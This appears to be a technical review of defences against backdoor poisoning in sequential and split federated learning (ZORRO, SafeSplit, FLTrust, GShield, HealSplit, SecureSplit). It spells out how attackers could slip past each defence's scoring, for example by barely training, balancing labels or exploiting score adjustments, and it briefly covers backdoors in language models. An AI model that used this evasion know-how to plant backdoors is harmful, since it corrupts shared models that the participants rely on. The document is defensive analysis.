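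The strongest evidence for ZORRO's detection is that backdoor accuracy stayed close to that of the perfect defence even when 80% of the clients were malicious, a case that SafeSplit's assumptions rule out. If eight of ten clients are malicious and the order repeats, at least four attackers must train in a row somewhere in the cycle. If clients had simply dropped the oldest model each time, a queue of three would then have held only attackers' models, so the scores must have kept most of those models out.

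### Three honest rounds before the attack

All these experiments started from the pretrained model. Assuming each client trains once per round, the attackers arrived after 30 honest turns in the tests with ten clients and after 300 in the tests with 100.

This head start supports both halves of the induction. It supplies the clean model the queue needs at the start, and it makes poisoned updates easier to spot because a backdoor has to contradict what the model has learned. Honest updates should be small because they refine a model that partly works, whereas in an untrained network the first honest updates may be large too.

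The fall in backdoor accuracy from 93.29% to 4.45% therefore measures how well ZORRO protects a model that starts out clean. This holds even though the attackers' positions are random, because a malicious client that goes first still receives a model from three rounds of honest training.

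## ZORRO's starting procedure: choosing an entry point that does not depend on client order

When no pretrained model is available, Sheybani and colleagues add one round before regular training. Every client trains alone from the same random model, and the last client picks one of the resulting models as the entry point, the model from which regular training begins. In their tests, the procedure picked an honest client's model every time, even when attackers came first in the order.

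Separate training removes the main advantage of going first. But the procedure picks the model that changed least, which might not come from an honest client. The paper also leaves out details that could make order matter again.

### The extra round

The paper describes the procedure in one paragraph, without a printed algorithm. With N clients and a queue that normally holds k models, it goes like this:

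1. The server creates a random model and gives all clients the same starting point.
2. Each client trains for one round on its own data. The server has to keep a separate copy of the backbone for each client, because otherwise one client's training would affect the next.
3. The queue temporarily grows from k places to N, and all N trained models enter it.
4. The last client computes the low-frequency score of every model and points to the one with the lowest score.
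5. Regular training starts from that model.

The choice of entry point should not depend on client order because every client in the extra round trains from the same random model, θ_0. Client i's update is T(θ_0, D_i), where T is training and D_i is the client's data. In regular sequential training, the update is T(θ_(i−1), D_i), and θ_(i−1) contains the work of every earlier client. If client 7 swaps places with client 1 in the extra round, both updates stay the same, apart from the randomness in training. The server receives the same N updates in a different order, so the same client has the lowest score.

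The common starting point also makes the scores easier to compare, since any difference between two updates must come from the clients' data or from how they trained. An honest client can't inherit a backdoor, because the only model it receives is the server's random one, so picking any honest client's model gives a clean starting point. In SafeSplit's first round, an honest client could instead be training a model that four malicious clients had already trained.

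The extra round is essentially a round of parallel federated learning without the averaging. Defences such as Krum could therefore work again, but only if most clients are honest. ZORRO's rule needs only one honest client to score lower than every attacker, so a single attacker with the lowest score defeats it. If each attacker had an independent 5% chance of scoring below all the honest clients, the attack would succeed about 10% of the time with two attackers and about 34% with eight.

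### The malicious-first experiment

Sheybani and colleagues tested groups of 5, 10, 15, 20 and 25 clients. A fifth of the clients were malicious in their standard setting, which means one attacker in the smallest group and five in the largest. They compared four cases:

- no defence, starting from a pretrained model
- ZORRO, starting from a pretrained model
- ZORRO with malicious clients first and no pretraining
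- ZORRO with malicious clients first and the new starting procedure

With the usual three runs for each group size, each case should cover 15 runs. The paper plots the backdoor accuracies without giving their values, but its text describes ZORRO's backdoor accuracy as low even without the starting procedure.

That is better than expected from the published rules, since a single malicious first client may be enough to defeat ZORRO if the queue starts empty. The paper doesn't specify what the queue contained at the start of these runs. The groups of 5 and 10 clients also had too few attackers to fill a queue of three. Groups of 15 or more had enough, and backdoor accuracy still stayed low.

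Honest training may have erased the early backdoor while ZORRO blocked later attempts to renew it. This would fit the timing experiments, in which early backdoors often faded quickly. But the plot has no undefended run with malicious clients first and no pretraining, so it can't separate ZORRO's effect from that of forgetting.

This also makes it hard to tell what the starting procedure adds. Sheybani and colleagues call it "critical for handling edge cases", but they don't identify a run in which ZORRO failed without it and succeeded with it.

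The evidence that the procedure picks honest clients is more direct, since it did so in all 15 runs. With a fifth of the clients malicious, 15 random picks would all be honest only 3.5% of the time, so the scores probably help. But 15 runs are too few to show that failures are rare. A procedure that failed 18% of the time would still have about a 5% chance of getting through 15 runs without a failure.

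The paper also says that the procedure performs about as well as a pretrained model. The plot supports this only for backdoor accuracy. It doesn't show main-task accuracy, so we can't tell from it whether the procedure leaves the model less accurate on ordinary images.

No later paper appears to have reused, repeated or criticised the procedure. *SecureSplit* includes a test in U-shaped split learning with two malicious clients among ten, but compares its results with SafeSplit's and doesn't discuss ZORRO. The earliest attack *SecureSplit* mentions starts in round 20, long after the first model exists.

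### A random model has nothing to contradict

ZORRO's scoring relies partly on a backdoor having to overwrite honest behaviour. The extra round starts from a random model, which hasn't learned any honest behaviour to overwrite.

Early in training, honest clients teach the model entirely new behaviour, so their updates cause large low-frequency changes too. An attacker's update is not necessarily larger than an honest one, even if the attacker's data labels some cars as cars and others, marked with a red rectangle, as birds. The network can fit both labels by learning to detect the rectangle.

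The scores may have worked for a simpler reason, which is that the attackers' labels were very unbalanced. An untrained model with ten classes gives each class a probability of about 10%. For each class, the output layer has a bias, a number added to that class's score. The first training step changes each bias in proportion to the gap between 10% and that class's share of the client's labels. Adding up the ten gaps, ignoring their signs, gives a rough measure of how hard a client pulls on the output layer:

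| Client | Largest class in its labels | Sum of the gaps |
|---|---|---|
| Honest, standard data (20% from one class, the rest from all classes) | 28% | 0.36 |
| Attacker with the same data, 75% of it relabelled as birds | 77% | 1.34 |
| Honest, very uneven data (60% from one class, the rest from all classes) | 64% | 1.08 |
| Attacker with 25% poisoned images, no real birds and equal numbers of the other nine classes | 25% | 0.30 |

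The standard attacker pulls almost four times as hard as a standard honest client because most of its labels are the same. A high score might therefore reflect unbalanced labels and be weak evidence of a backdoor. The honest client with very uneven data pulls three times as hard as the standard honest client, while the careful attacker pulls less than either honest client.

This calculation covers only the first step and ten of the 14,666 parameters that ZORRO scores for ResNet-18. The same gaps affect the output layer's other 5,120 parameters, but later steps and the head could change the ranking. The calculation shows how an attacker might get a low score, but it is not a prediction that one would.

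A careful attacker can still be effective. When Sheybani and colleagues adapted an attack from parallel training and poisoned only 25% of the attackers' data, backdoor accuracy reached 78% without a defence. ZORRO stopped that attack in the standard setting, where training starts from a pretrained model, but the researchers report no test of the starting procedure against it.

### The smallest update may come from a client that barely trained

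ZORRO's score adds up how much a client's head and tail have changed. A client that leaves both untouched scores zero and wins.

This can happen to some extent without any attack. Suppose a small clinic has 200 images and a large hospital has 20,000. With batches of 50, one round is 4 training steps for the clinic and 400 for the hospital. The clinic's model will probably have changed far less, so it is likely to become the entry point. That model would be clean but hardly better than the random one, and the hospital's work would be wasted.

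An attacker could exploit the same preference on purpose by poisoning its copy of the unchecked backbone and barely changing its head and tail. The server can detect a client that does no training by counting the batches that pass through the backbone, but it wouldn't notice this attacker, whose batches would arrive as usual.

An attacker who wins the extra round could do more damage than in a regular round, because every later client would start from a model derived from the attacker's. The attacker would still need a backbone that works with an almost random head and tail, and Sheybani and colleagues don't report testing this attack.

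Requiring clients to prove how they trained would help with part of this problem. *ZKSL* (Zheng, Wei and colleagues, 2026) uses zero-knowledge proofs against participants who manipulate how they run their part of a divided network. If a client had to prove that its update came from training on data it had committed to in advance, it could no longer leave its layers untouched and pretend to have trained them, but the data could still be poisoned.

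A simpler fix would be to pick a model with a middling score instead of the lowest one. That would rule out clients that barely trained, as long as there were only a few of them. But if attackers outnumbered honest clients, the model with the middling score could be an attacker's, and ZORRO would lose its advantage of not needing an honest majority.

### How β could bring order back

In regular rounds, ZORRO uses β to raise the oldest model's score and lower the newest one's. The paper says that the last client applies ZORRO to the longer list in the extra round, but not whether that includes this adjustment.

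If the adjustment does apply, order matters again. Suppose three honest clients have scores of 10, 11 and 12, and a malicious client in last place has a score of 13:

| Place | Client | Raw score | Score adjusted with β = 0.7 |
|---|---|---|---|
| First | Honest | 10 | 14.3 |
| Second | Honest | 11 | 11 |
| Third | Honest | 12 | 12 |
| Last | Malicious | 13 | 9.1 |

The attacker has the highest raw score and the lowest adjusted score, so its model becomes the entry point. If the attacker goes first instead, with the same four updates and the honest clients in the same order, its adjusted score rises to 18.6, the last honest client's falls from 12 to 8.4, and an honest model becomes the entry point.

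The paper's algorithm for the proof gives the same result in the first case. It adjusts only the newest score before picking the lowest, so it compares 10, 11, 12 and 9.1 and picks the attacker's model.

With this adjustment, β favours the client that goes last and penalises the one that goes first. The malicious-first experiment would then have been an easy test, because an attacker went first and an honest client went last. Putting the attackers last would be a much harder test. When a server shuffles ten clients, two of them malicious, an attacker comes last 20% of the time.

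The paper doesn't link to ZORRO's code, which would show which version the experiments used, and the appendices of the full paper don't settle the question. The problem is easy to avoid, because setting β to 1 for this one choice would remove the effect of position. All the models in the extra round are equally new, so there is no reason to favour the last one. Training wouldn't stall as it did with β = 1 in regular rounds, because the client makes this choice only once.

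Order could also matter if the models pass from client to client in the extra round, as they do in regular training. The last client could then compute everyone else's scores before finishing its own training, and a malicious one could adjust its training until its score was just low enough to win.

To prevent this, the server could wait for a hash of every client's model before anyone sees another client's layers. Clients already send such hashes in ZORRO, so only the timing would need to change. The last client would also have to prove that it picked the right model, as clients do in regular rounds, because a malicious one could otherwise pick its own. The description of the extra round doesn't mention a proof for this step, though the phrase "applies ZORRO" may be meant to include one.

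### The first regular turn

ZORRO's induction argument requires a clean model, which choosing a clean entry point provides. But the first client in the regular round can still be malicious, and the queue it joins may not reliably show what a normal update looks like.

The models from the extra round all started from random numbers, so their updates are probably large. A regular client starts from a partly trained model and may need to change it less. Suppose the queue holds three models from the extra round with scores of 300, 310 and 320, and an honest client's first regular update would score 150. If a malicious client goes first and scores 250, its adjusted score of 175 is the lowest in the queue, so the next client trains from the poisoned model. The attacker's update is much larger than an honest one would have been, but ZORRO has no honest regular update to compare it with.

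These numbers are invented, and the gap may be smaller in practice. Sheybani and colleagues ran the procedure with malicious clients first and describe the outcome as comparable to pretraining, so any early failures didn't leave a strong backdoor at the end. They don't report backdoor accuracy after the first few regular turns, when this problem would appear.

The paper also doesn't explain how the queue shrinks from N models back to k. If it keeps the models with the lowest scores, the entry point stays in the queue. If it keeps the newest ones, models from attackers at the end of the list could fill most of the remaining places. The pointer would still direct the first regular client to the clean entry point, but later clients might have only poisoned models to fall back on.

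The paper overstates the similarity when it calls the procedure and a pretrained model "functionally equivalent". With ten clients, the pretrained model had about 30 turns of honest training, while the entry point has had one, on one client's data. The entry point has therefore learned less honest behaviour for a backdoor to contradict, and if that client's images come mostly from one class, it may have learned little about the other classes.

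### What the extra round costs

The extra round takes N client turns and keeps the result of only one, so with ten clients it discards nine turns of training. Over 50 regular rounds, the extra round adds 2% to the total amount of training. It could take less time than a regular round because the clients don't have to wait for each other. If the server can run all the backbones at once, the extra round takes only as long as the slowest client.

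The server must store all N backbones until the last client has made its choice. At four bytes per parameter, a ResNet-18 backbone takes about 45 megabytes, so ten clients need about 450 megabytes. For WideResNet52, the larger network that Sheybani and colleagues trained with 100 clients, the total is about 27 gigabytes. A data centre can easily store this, but in regular rounds ZORRO needs to store only three or four backbones.

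The last client's proof also grows, because it has to cover N models instead of the usual four. If the work increases in proportion, the proof for 100 clients takes 25 times as long as a regular one, so a ten-second proof would take a little over four minutes. The longer proof is needed only once, so it shouldn't be a serious obstacle unless the last client is a weak device.

The most serious drawback is probably the loss of privacy, because the last client receives the heads and tails of all the others, which the short queue normally prevents. It also has the random model they started from, so it can work out exactly how each client's training changed those layers, and these changes can reveal information about the training data. A malicious client that happens to come last gets all of this while following the protocol.

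ZORRO's own proofs might make this exposure unnecessary. Each client could compute and publish its own model's score, and prove to the server that the score matches the model's hash. Once all the hashes and scores were in, the server could announce the lowest score. No client would have to see everyone else's layers, the proofs could run at the same time, and no one would have the special role of last client. But a client that barely trained would still win, because the selection rule would be the same.

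## Other ways to get a clean start: trusted data, attack-free rounds and pretrained models

ZORRO's starting procedure looks for a clean model among those the clients produce. A consortium could instead rely on opening rounds without attacks, a small set of clean data, or a pretrained model. Researchers developed most of these methods for parallel federated learning, so they need adapting for clients who train in turn.

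### Opening rounds without attackers

Sameera K. M., Nicolazzo and colleagues (2025), in *GShield*, describe a defence that spends its first rounds recording what honest updates look like. It assumes that no client attacks during these "safe rounds". In each one, the server does the following:

1. It takes every client's gradient for the last layer and measures how closely these gradients agree in direction, using cosine similarity (1 means the same direction, 0 perpendicular and −1 opposite).
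2. It sorts the clients into two clusters by their similarity scores.
3. It treats the larger, denser cluster as honest and averages only that cluster's updates into the model.
4. It records the mean and standard deviation of the cluster's similarity scores.

After the last safe round, the server averages these figures to get a mean μ and a standard deviation σ, which define a Gaussian model (a bell curve) of normal behaviour. In each later round, it computes d = |s − μ|/σ for each client, where s is the client's similarity score, and rejects the client's update if d exceeds a fixed limit.

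The researchers simulated 50 clients, half of whom took part in each round. The attackers didn't use a trigger. They relabelled one class as another, and the researchers measured how much of that class the model still recognised. These are the results with 25% malicious clients:

| Data | Best competing defence, 5 safe rounds | GShield, 5 safe rounds | GShield, 15 safe rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| CIC-Darknet2020 (network traffic) | 0.2% | 76.8% | 62.3% |
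| CSE-CIC-IDS2018 (network traffic) | 59.9% | 83.7% | 91.2% |
| Fashion-MNIST (clothing) | 88.8% | 92.3% | 94.0% |
| EMNIST (handwritten digits) | 87.3% | 97.9% | 88.4% |

The paper's headline improvement of 43 to 65 percentage points comes from CIC-Darknet2020 with 5% malicious clients, as its table shows, although it is listed in the text under the other traffic dataset. More safe rounds helped on two datasets and hurt on the other two. The paper gives no error margins, so these differences could be noise.

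In the tests, the attackers joined only after the safe rounds had ended, so the results don't show what happens if attackers are present during those rounds. Clustering should give some protection, because a few early attackers would probably end up in the smaller cluster. But if the attackers form the larger cluster, the server builds the model from their updates alone and also records their behaviour as normal.

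Attackers could make the profile too strict or too loose, because it stores only how closely clients agree and not what they are teaching the model. Suppose honest clients usually have similarity scores around 0.6, and colluding attackers send nearly identical updates that give μ = 0.95 and σ = 0.02. The server then rejects an honest client with a score of 0.6, because that score is 17.5 standard deviations from the mean. The attackers could also make their updates vary so much that σ becomes large and almost any later update passes.

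Attack-free rounds are unlikely to happen by luck. Even if only two of 50 clients are malicious and half the clients are chosen at random each round, the chance that neither takes part in any of five rounds is about 1 in 1,100. Someone has to arrange the safe period, for example by admitting only known clients at first. An attacker who waits until this period ends does not harm GShield's profile, so GShield is most exposed to those who attack early.

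GShield also can't run unchanged when clients take turns. Sameera K. M. and colleagues write that their clients trained sequentially, but this describes how one computer ran the simulation, and every client in a round started from the same model. In true sequential training, a server could collect updates over several turns and cluster them, but even honest updates would differ because each client starts from a different model. The safe period would also have to cover the first turns, which the attacker holds in a malicious-first order. With two attackers among ten clients, only 22% of random orders start with five honest clients.

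### A small set of clean data

A server with its own clean data doesn't need to assume that early clients are honest. *FLTrust* (Cao, Fang and colleagues, 2020) gives the server a "root dataset" of about 100 examples, which its staff could collect and label by hand. In each round, the server starts from the same model as the clients and trains it on the root data to get a reference update, g_0.

The trust score of client i is the cosine similarity between its update g_i and the reference, with negative values set to zero:

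TS_i = max(0, cos(g_i, g_0))

The server then rescales every update to the length of its own and averages them, weighted by trust:

g = Σ_i TS_i (‖g_0‖/‖g_i‖) g_i / Σ_i TS_i

These experiments are closer to the malicious-first case than the GShield tests because they started from random models and the attackers were active in every round. With 20 malicious clients among 100 on CIFAR-10, an attack that enlarges backdoored updates had a backdoor accuracy of 100% under plain averaging and 2% under FLTrust. Test error under FLTrust was 18%, close to the 16% of plain averaging with no attack.

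The root data must resemble the clients' data. When 60% of the root set came from one class, an attack designed against FLTrust raised the error on CIFAR-10 to 68%. When 80% came from one class, the error was 90% even without an attack, which is no better than guessing. A consortium that gets all its clean scans from one specialist clinic could have this problem. Cao and colleagues acknowledge that FLTrust may fail if someone poisons the root data.

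*Robust Federated Learning under Adversarial Attacks via Loss-Based Client Clustering* (Kritharakis, Jakovetic and colleagues, 2025) uses clean data more directly. The server measures each client's model by its loss on the trusted data, splits the models into a low-loss group and a high-loss group, and averages those in the low-loss group. The method requires only an honest server and one honest client, and it can be used without knowing how many other clients are malicious.

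The reasoning is easiest to follow if the server keeps only the model with the lowest loss. That loss can't be higher than the loss of any honest client's model, whatever the attackers submit. If losses on the trusted data differ from true losses by at most δ, then

true loss of the chosen model ≤ average true loss of the honest models + 2δ

When five of ten clients were malicious and flipped labels on MNIST, accuracy was 98.4% with this method, compared with 36.7% with plain averaging and 49.8% with Multi-Krum. On CIFAR-10, Multi-Krum did slightly better, at 65.1% against 64.9%, but the researchers had given it the exact number of attackers. The server's trusted dataset was also much larger than FLTrust's root set. For CIFAR-10, the set-up implies 5,000 images, as many as each client held.

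The attacks began only in round 15 of 50, and none of them used a trigger. The lack of triggers is the more important limit, because a backdoored model can have a low loss on clean data. The bound above covers ordinary inputs but not triggered ones.

*Federated Art Chase* (Perifanis and Pavlidis, 2026) shows that testing a model on clean data may reveal little about a backdoor. Ten clients trained a model to recognise sketches, and the malicious ones added a trigger to a fifth of their data. With half the clients malicious and no defence, backdoor accuracy reached 31.3%, while accuracy on clean sketches fell by only about half a percentage point.

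FLTrust evaluates each update by its direction rather than by the client model's performance on clean data, and it weakened this backdoor. With a root set of 1,000 sketches, it lowered backdoor accuracy from 21.9% to 1.8% with three malicious clients, and from 31.3% to 4.0% with five. When all ten clients were malicious, backdoor accuracy fell only from 54.7% to 50.2%. Each figure comes from a single run, and the attackers didn't adapt to the defence.

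### What changes when clients take turns

FLTrust loses most of its protection if the server applies it to one client at a time. With a single update, the trust score appears above and below the line in the formula and cancels out:

g = (‖g_0‖/‖g_1‖) g_1, provided TS_1 > 0

A barely trusted update therefore counts as much as a fully trusted one. The only remaining safeguards are that the update must point at least slightly in the reference direction and that the server adjusts its length.

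The direction check would not have stopped any client in Perifanis and Pavlidis's experiments, because every client had a positive trust score in every round. In the backdoor test with three attackers, trust scores averaged 0.42 for honest clients and 0.22 for malicious ones. FLTrust worked by reducing the attackers' combined weight from 34% to 18%, but in sequential training a malicious client has all the weight during its own turn.

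The length adjustment would help less too, because an attacker who doesn't face averaging has no need to enlarge its update.

One remedy is to leave out the division, so that each client moves the model in proportion to its trust score. With the scores above, a malicious turn would move the model about half as far as an honest one. The server could also reject updates that score below a threshold. These changes follow from the formula, but they would need testing.

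A malicious first client might still score well, because an untrained model has so much ordinary learning to do. Suppose the client's update combines ordinary learning, which matches the reference direction, with a backdoor at right angles to it. If the two parts have lengths 3 and 1, the trust score is 3/√10, or about 0.95. Later in training, when the ordinary part may have shrunk to 0.3, an update with the same backdoor would score only 0.29. Clean data let the server check the first update, but the check is probably weakest then.

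The loss test has a similar weakness. With only one new model per turn, the server can't sort losses into two groups, so it would have to compare the loss before and after the turn. A ten-class model that spreads its guesses evenly has a loss of about 2.3. Almost any real training lowers this loss, including training that mixes a backdoor with plenty of clean examples.

Both methods would fit better in ZORRO's extra round, where all clients start from the same random model. The server could choose among the resulting models by their loss on trusted data instead of by the size of their updates. It would reject the model of a client that barely trained, because that model would still be close to guessing, but it could still choose a well-trained model with a backdoor.

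The simplest use of clean data may be for the server to train first. Cao and colleagues found that training on 100 root examples alone gave an error of 21% on one version of MNIST. That is too high for a finished model, but a much better starting point than random weights. ZORRO's queue would start with a clean model, and a backdoor would have to overwrite some behaviour learned from clean data. Training first wouldn't close the gap in SafeSplit's first round, because the printed algorithm accepts the first six backbones whatever model they started from.

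### When the server holds only the backbone

In U-shaped split learning, the server can train the first model this way because it can create all three parts before handing the head and tail to a client. Checking later models is harder because measuring a loss on trusted images requires the current head, backbone and tail, and the server has only the backbone. An old copy of the head and tail wouldn't work because the clients keep changing those layers.

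The clients could send their heads and tails to the server, but the U-shaped arrangement is partly meant to keep these from the server. A better option is to give the clean data to a trusted client. Kritharakis and colleagues already allow for an honest client that temporarily takes the server's role. In split learning, such a client could receive the head and tail after every turn, run the trusted images through the whole network and report the loss. For ResNet-18, it would receive fewer than 15,000 parameters each time, so the transfer would take little bandwidth. But this client would see everyone's private layers, which ZORRO's short queue is meant to prevent.

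FLTrust would need more from the trusted client, which would have to train to produce a reference update, not just run a forward pass. The trusted client would have to start from the same three parts as the client under examination, and the server would have to keep a second copy of the backbone for it. The two clients could train at the same time, so each turn needn't take much longer.

*HealSplit* (Xie and Lyu, 2025) tested ten defences in split federated learning, a related kind of split training in which clients train in parallel and servers average both parts of the network. With two malicious clients among ten on MNIST, FLTrust had an accuracy of 96.5% without an attack. When the attackers altered both their model weights and the data they sent to the server, its accuracy fell to 11.3%, compared with 68.2% for plain averaging, which has no defence. Xie and Lyu attribute the poor results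 of such defences to the lack of complete model updates in split training. Although they were promoting their own method, FLTrust's result is still a reason not to move it to a divided network without redesigning it.

### Split-learning defences without outside trust

HealSplit uses no separate clean dataset. The server links similar outputs from the clients' layers into a graph and treats tight clusters with few connections to the rest as poisoned. It replaces them with synthetic outputs from a generator, a network that learns from the outputs that passed this check. When attackers poisoned both their images and the data they sent to the server, HealSplit's accuracy on MNIST was 93.9%, compared with 9.2% under plain averaging.

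This depends on having clean outputs alongside the poisoned ones. If clients took turns and an attacker went first, all the early outputs would be the attacker's, and the generator could learn to imitate them. Xie and Lyu acknowledge a version of this problem. When they tested an attacker that disguises its outputs, the poisoned outputs evaded the detector and corrupted the later stages. Accuracy fell noticeably but stayed above that of the other defences. HealSplit also requires clients to send their labels to the server, which the U-shaped arrangement avoids.

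SecureSplit assumes that most training data are clean, and it filters individual examples rather than whole clients. The server transforms the outputs to separate clean examples from poisoned ones, finds the median of the transformed outputs, and draws the smallest sphere around it that contains half of them. It then enlarges the sphere, adding more when the examples vary less, and discards every example outside it.

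In SecureSplit's main setting, clients train in parallel, each with different information about the same people or objects. Its researchers also adapted it to U-shaped split learning with clients training in turn. On CIFAR-10, backdoor accuracy was 94% without a defence, 32% with SafeSplit and 4% with SecureSplit. On MNIST, the figures were 92%, 23% and 5%. SafeSplit did much worse here than in Rieger and colleagues' own tests, where backdoor accuracy was 0.3% or less on both datasets. *SecureSplit* doesn't explain the difference. SafeSplit's paper has no link to code, so SecureSplit's researchers may have had to write their own version.

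A filter of this kind compares the examples in a batch with each other, so it doesn't need an earlier honest model. This is a clear advantage when the first client is malicious. But in sequential training, the whole batch comes from one client. If a malicious client poisons three quarters of its data, as in ZORRO's standard experiment, most of the examples in its turn are poisoned. The median could then fall among the poisoned examples, and the server would discard the clean ones. *SecureSplit* describes the sequential test as following SafeSplit's configuration but doesn't state what share of the data the attackers poisoned.

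None of these five defences was designed for clients who take turns:

| Defence | What it relies on | When attacks began in the main tests | How clients train |
|---|---|---|---|
| GShield | Attack-free opening rounds | After 5, 10 or 15 rounds | In parallel |
| FLTrust | Clean data at the server | First round | In parallel |
| Kritharakis and colleagues | Clean data at the server and one honest client | Round 15 of 50 | In parallel |
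| HealSplit | Enough clean outputs for its detector and generator | No delayed start described | In parallel, with averaging |
| SecureSplit | A majority of clean examples | Round 80 of 120 | In parallel, with one test in turn |

### Starting from a pretrained model

A pretrained model can remove the need for an honest first client, but only if it has already learned the task. A general model, such as one trained on ImageNet photographs, has useful features but hasn't learned which of them go with the new labels. When Perifanis and Pavlidis gave an ImageNet model a new, random last layer, it recognised 6.0% of sketches in ten classes, which is worse than guessing. After they trained it centrally on 40,000 clean sketches, it recognised 97.5%.

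In the first situation, a malicious first client would still teach the model its labels. A backdoor would have to overwrite what the model had already learned only in the second situation. SafeSplit's CIFAR-100 experiment, which used an ImageNet model with a new final layer, was closer to the first.

Freezing most of the network makes an attack even harder. The clients in the sketch experiments trained only the last layer, about 1.3% of the parameters, so an attacker had to build its backdoor from features the model already had. Even with every client malicious and no defence, backdoor accuracy was only 54.7% after 50 rounds, although it was still rising. In U-shaped split learning, a frozen backbone would also block an attack that ZORRO doesn't prevent, in which a client poisons the unchecked backbone and barely changes its own layers. However, a frozen backbone can't adapt to the clients'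 data.

Starting from a pretrained model means trusting its supplier, who in effect trained first. If the supplier planted a backdoor, SafeSplit and ZORRO could both miss it, because they score what clients change and no client made this change. Every model in ZORRO's queue could carry the backdoor even if every client were honest and every update looked normal. Freezing the backbone would then prevent later training from overwriting the backdoor.

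Recent work shows that a malicious starting component can also expose training data. *From Efficiency to Leakage* (2026) examines federated fine-tuning of language models, in which clients freeze the main model and train small added layers called adapters. A malicious server sets one adapter's starting values so that the clients' updates reveal their training text. The attack aims to recover much of a chosen client's data even when encryption hides individual updates and the server sees only their sum.

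This "privacy backdoor" steals data and has no trigger that changes the model's answers. The attacker is the server, which SafeSplit and ZORRO assume to be honest. The attack is evidence that clients shouldn't accept a starting model without checking it, but not that ordinary backdoors in downloaded models survive collaborative training.

The evidence on whether backdoors survive further training is indirect and mixed. Clean training weakened one of Souly and colleagues' language-model backdoors only slowly, but almost erased another. A backdoor in a pretrained model could persist or fade, depending on how it was planted and how much the clients train.

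A consortium can reduce the risk by training its own starting model on public data it has checked. If it downloads a model instead, a published hash can confirm that nobody altered the file in transit, but not that the supplier was honest.

### When clients take turns to pretrain

Clients can also produce the starting model themselves. In *CyclicFL* (2023), selected devices train a model one after another, and ordinary parallel training then begins from the result. This method needs no public data and improved the best accuracy by up to 14.11% compared with starting from random models.

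The paper argues that the method fits into any security-critical system because devices never reveal their data. That protects privacy, but it doesn't stop a device from training on poisoned data. The first device receives a random model, as in sequential training, and the last one sends its model directly to all the others. If ten of 100 devices are malicious and the server picks ten at random for pretraining, there is a 67% chance that at least one attacker takes part.

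The parallel stage that follows might not catch a backdoor in the starting model. Krum would compare updates that all start from the same poisoned model, and FLTrust's server would compute its reference update from that model too. The server's clean data contain no trigger, so the reference would give little sign of the backdoor. Honest training might still erase the backdoor, as it often did in the experiments with backdoors planted early in parallel training.

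A safer version would give the pretraining turns only to clients that the consortium has vetted. The consortium would have to trust fewer clients than if it vetted everyone, because the rest join only after a clean model exists. If the vetting works, no attacker trains first, though the order of the pretraining turns can still affect accuracy.
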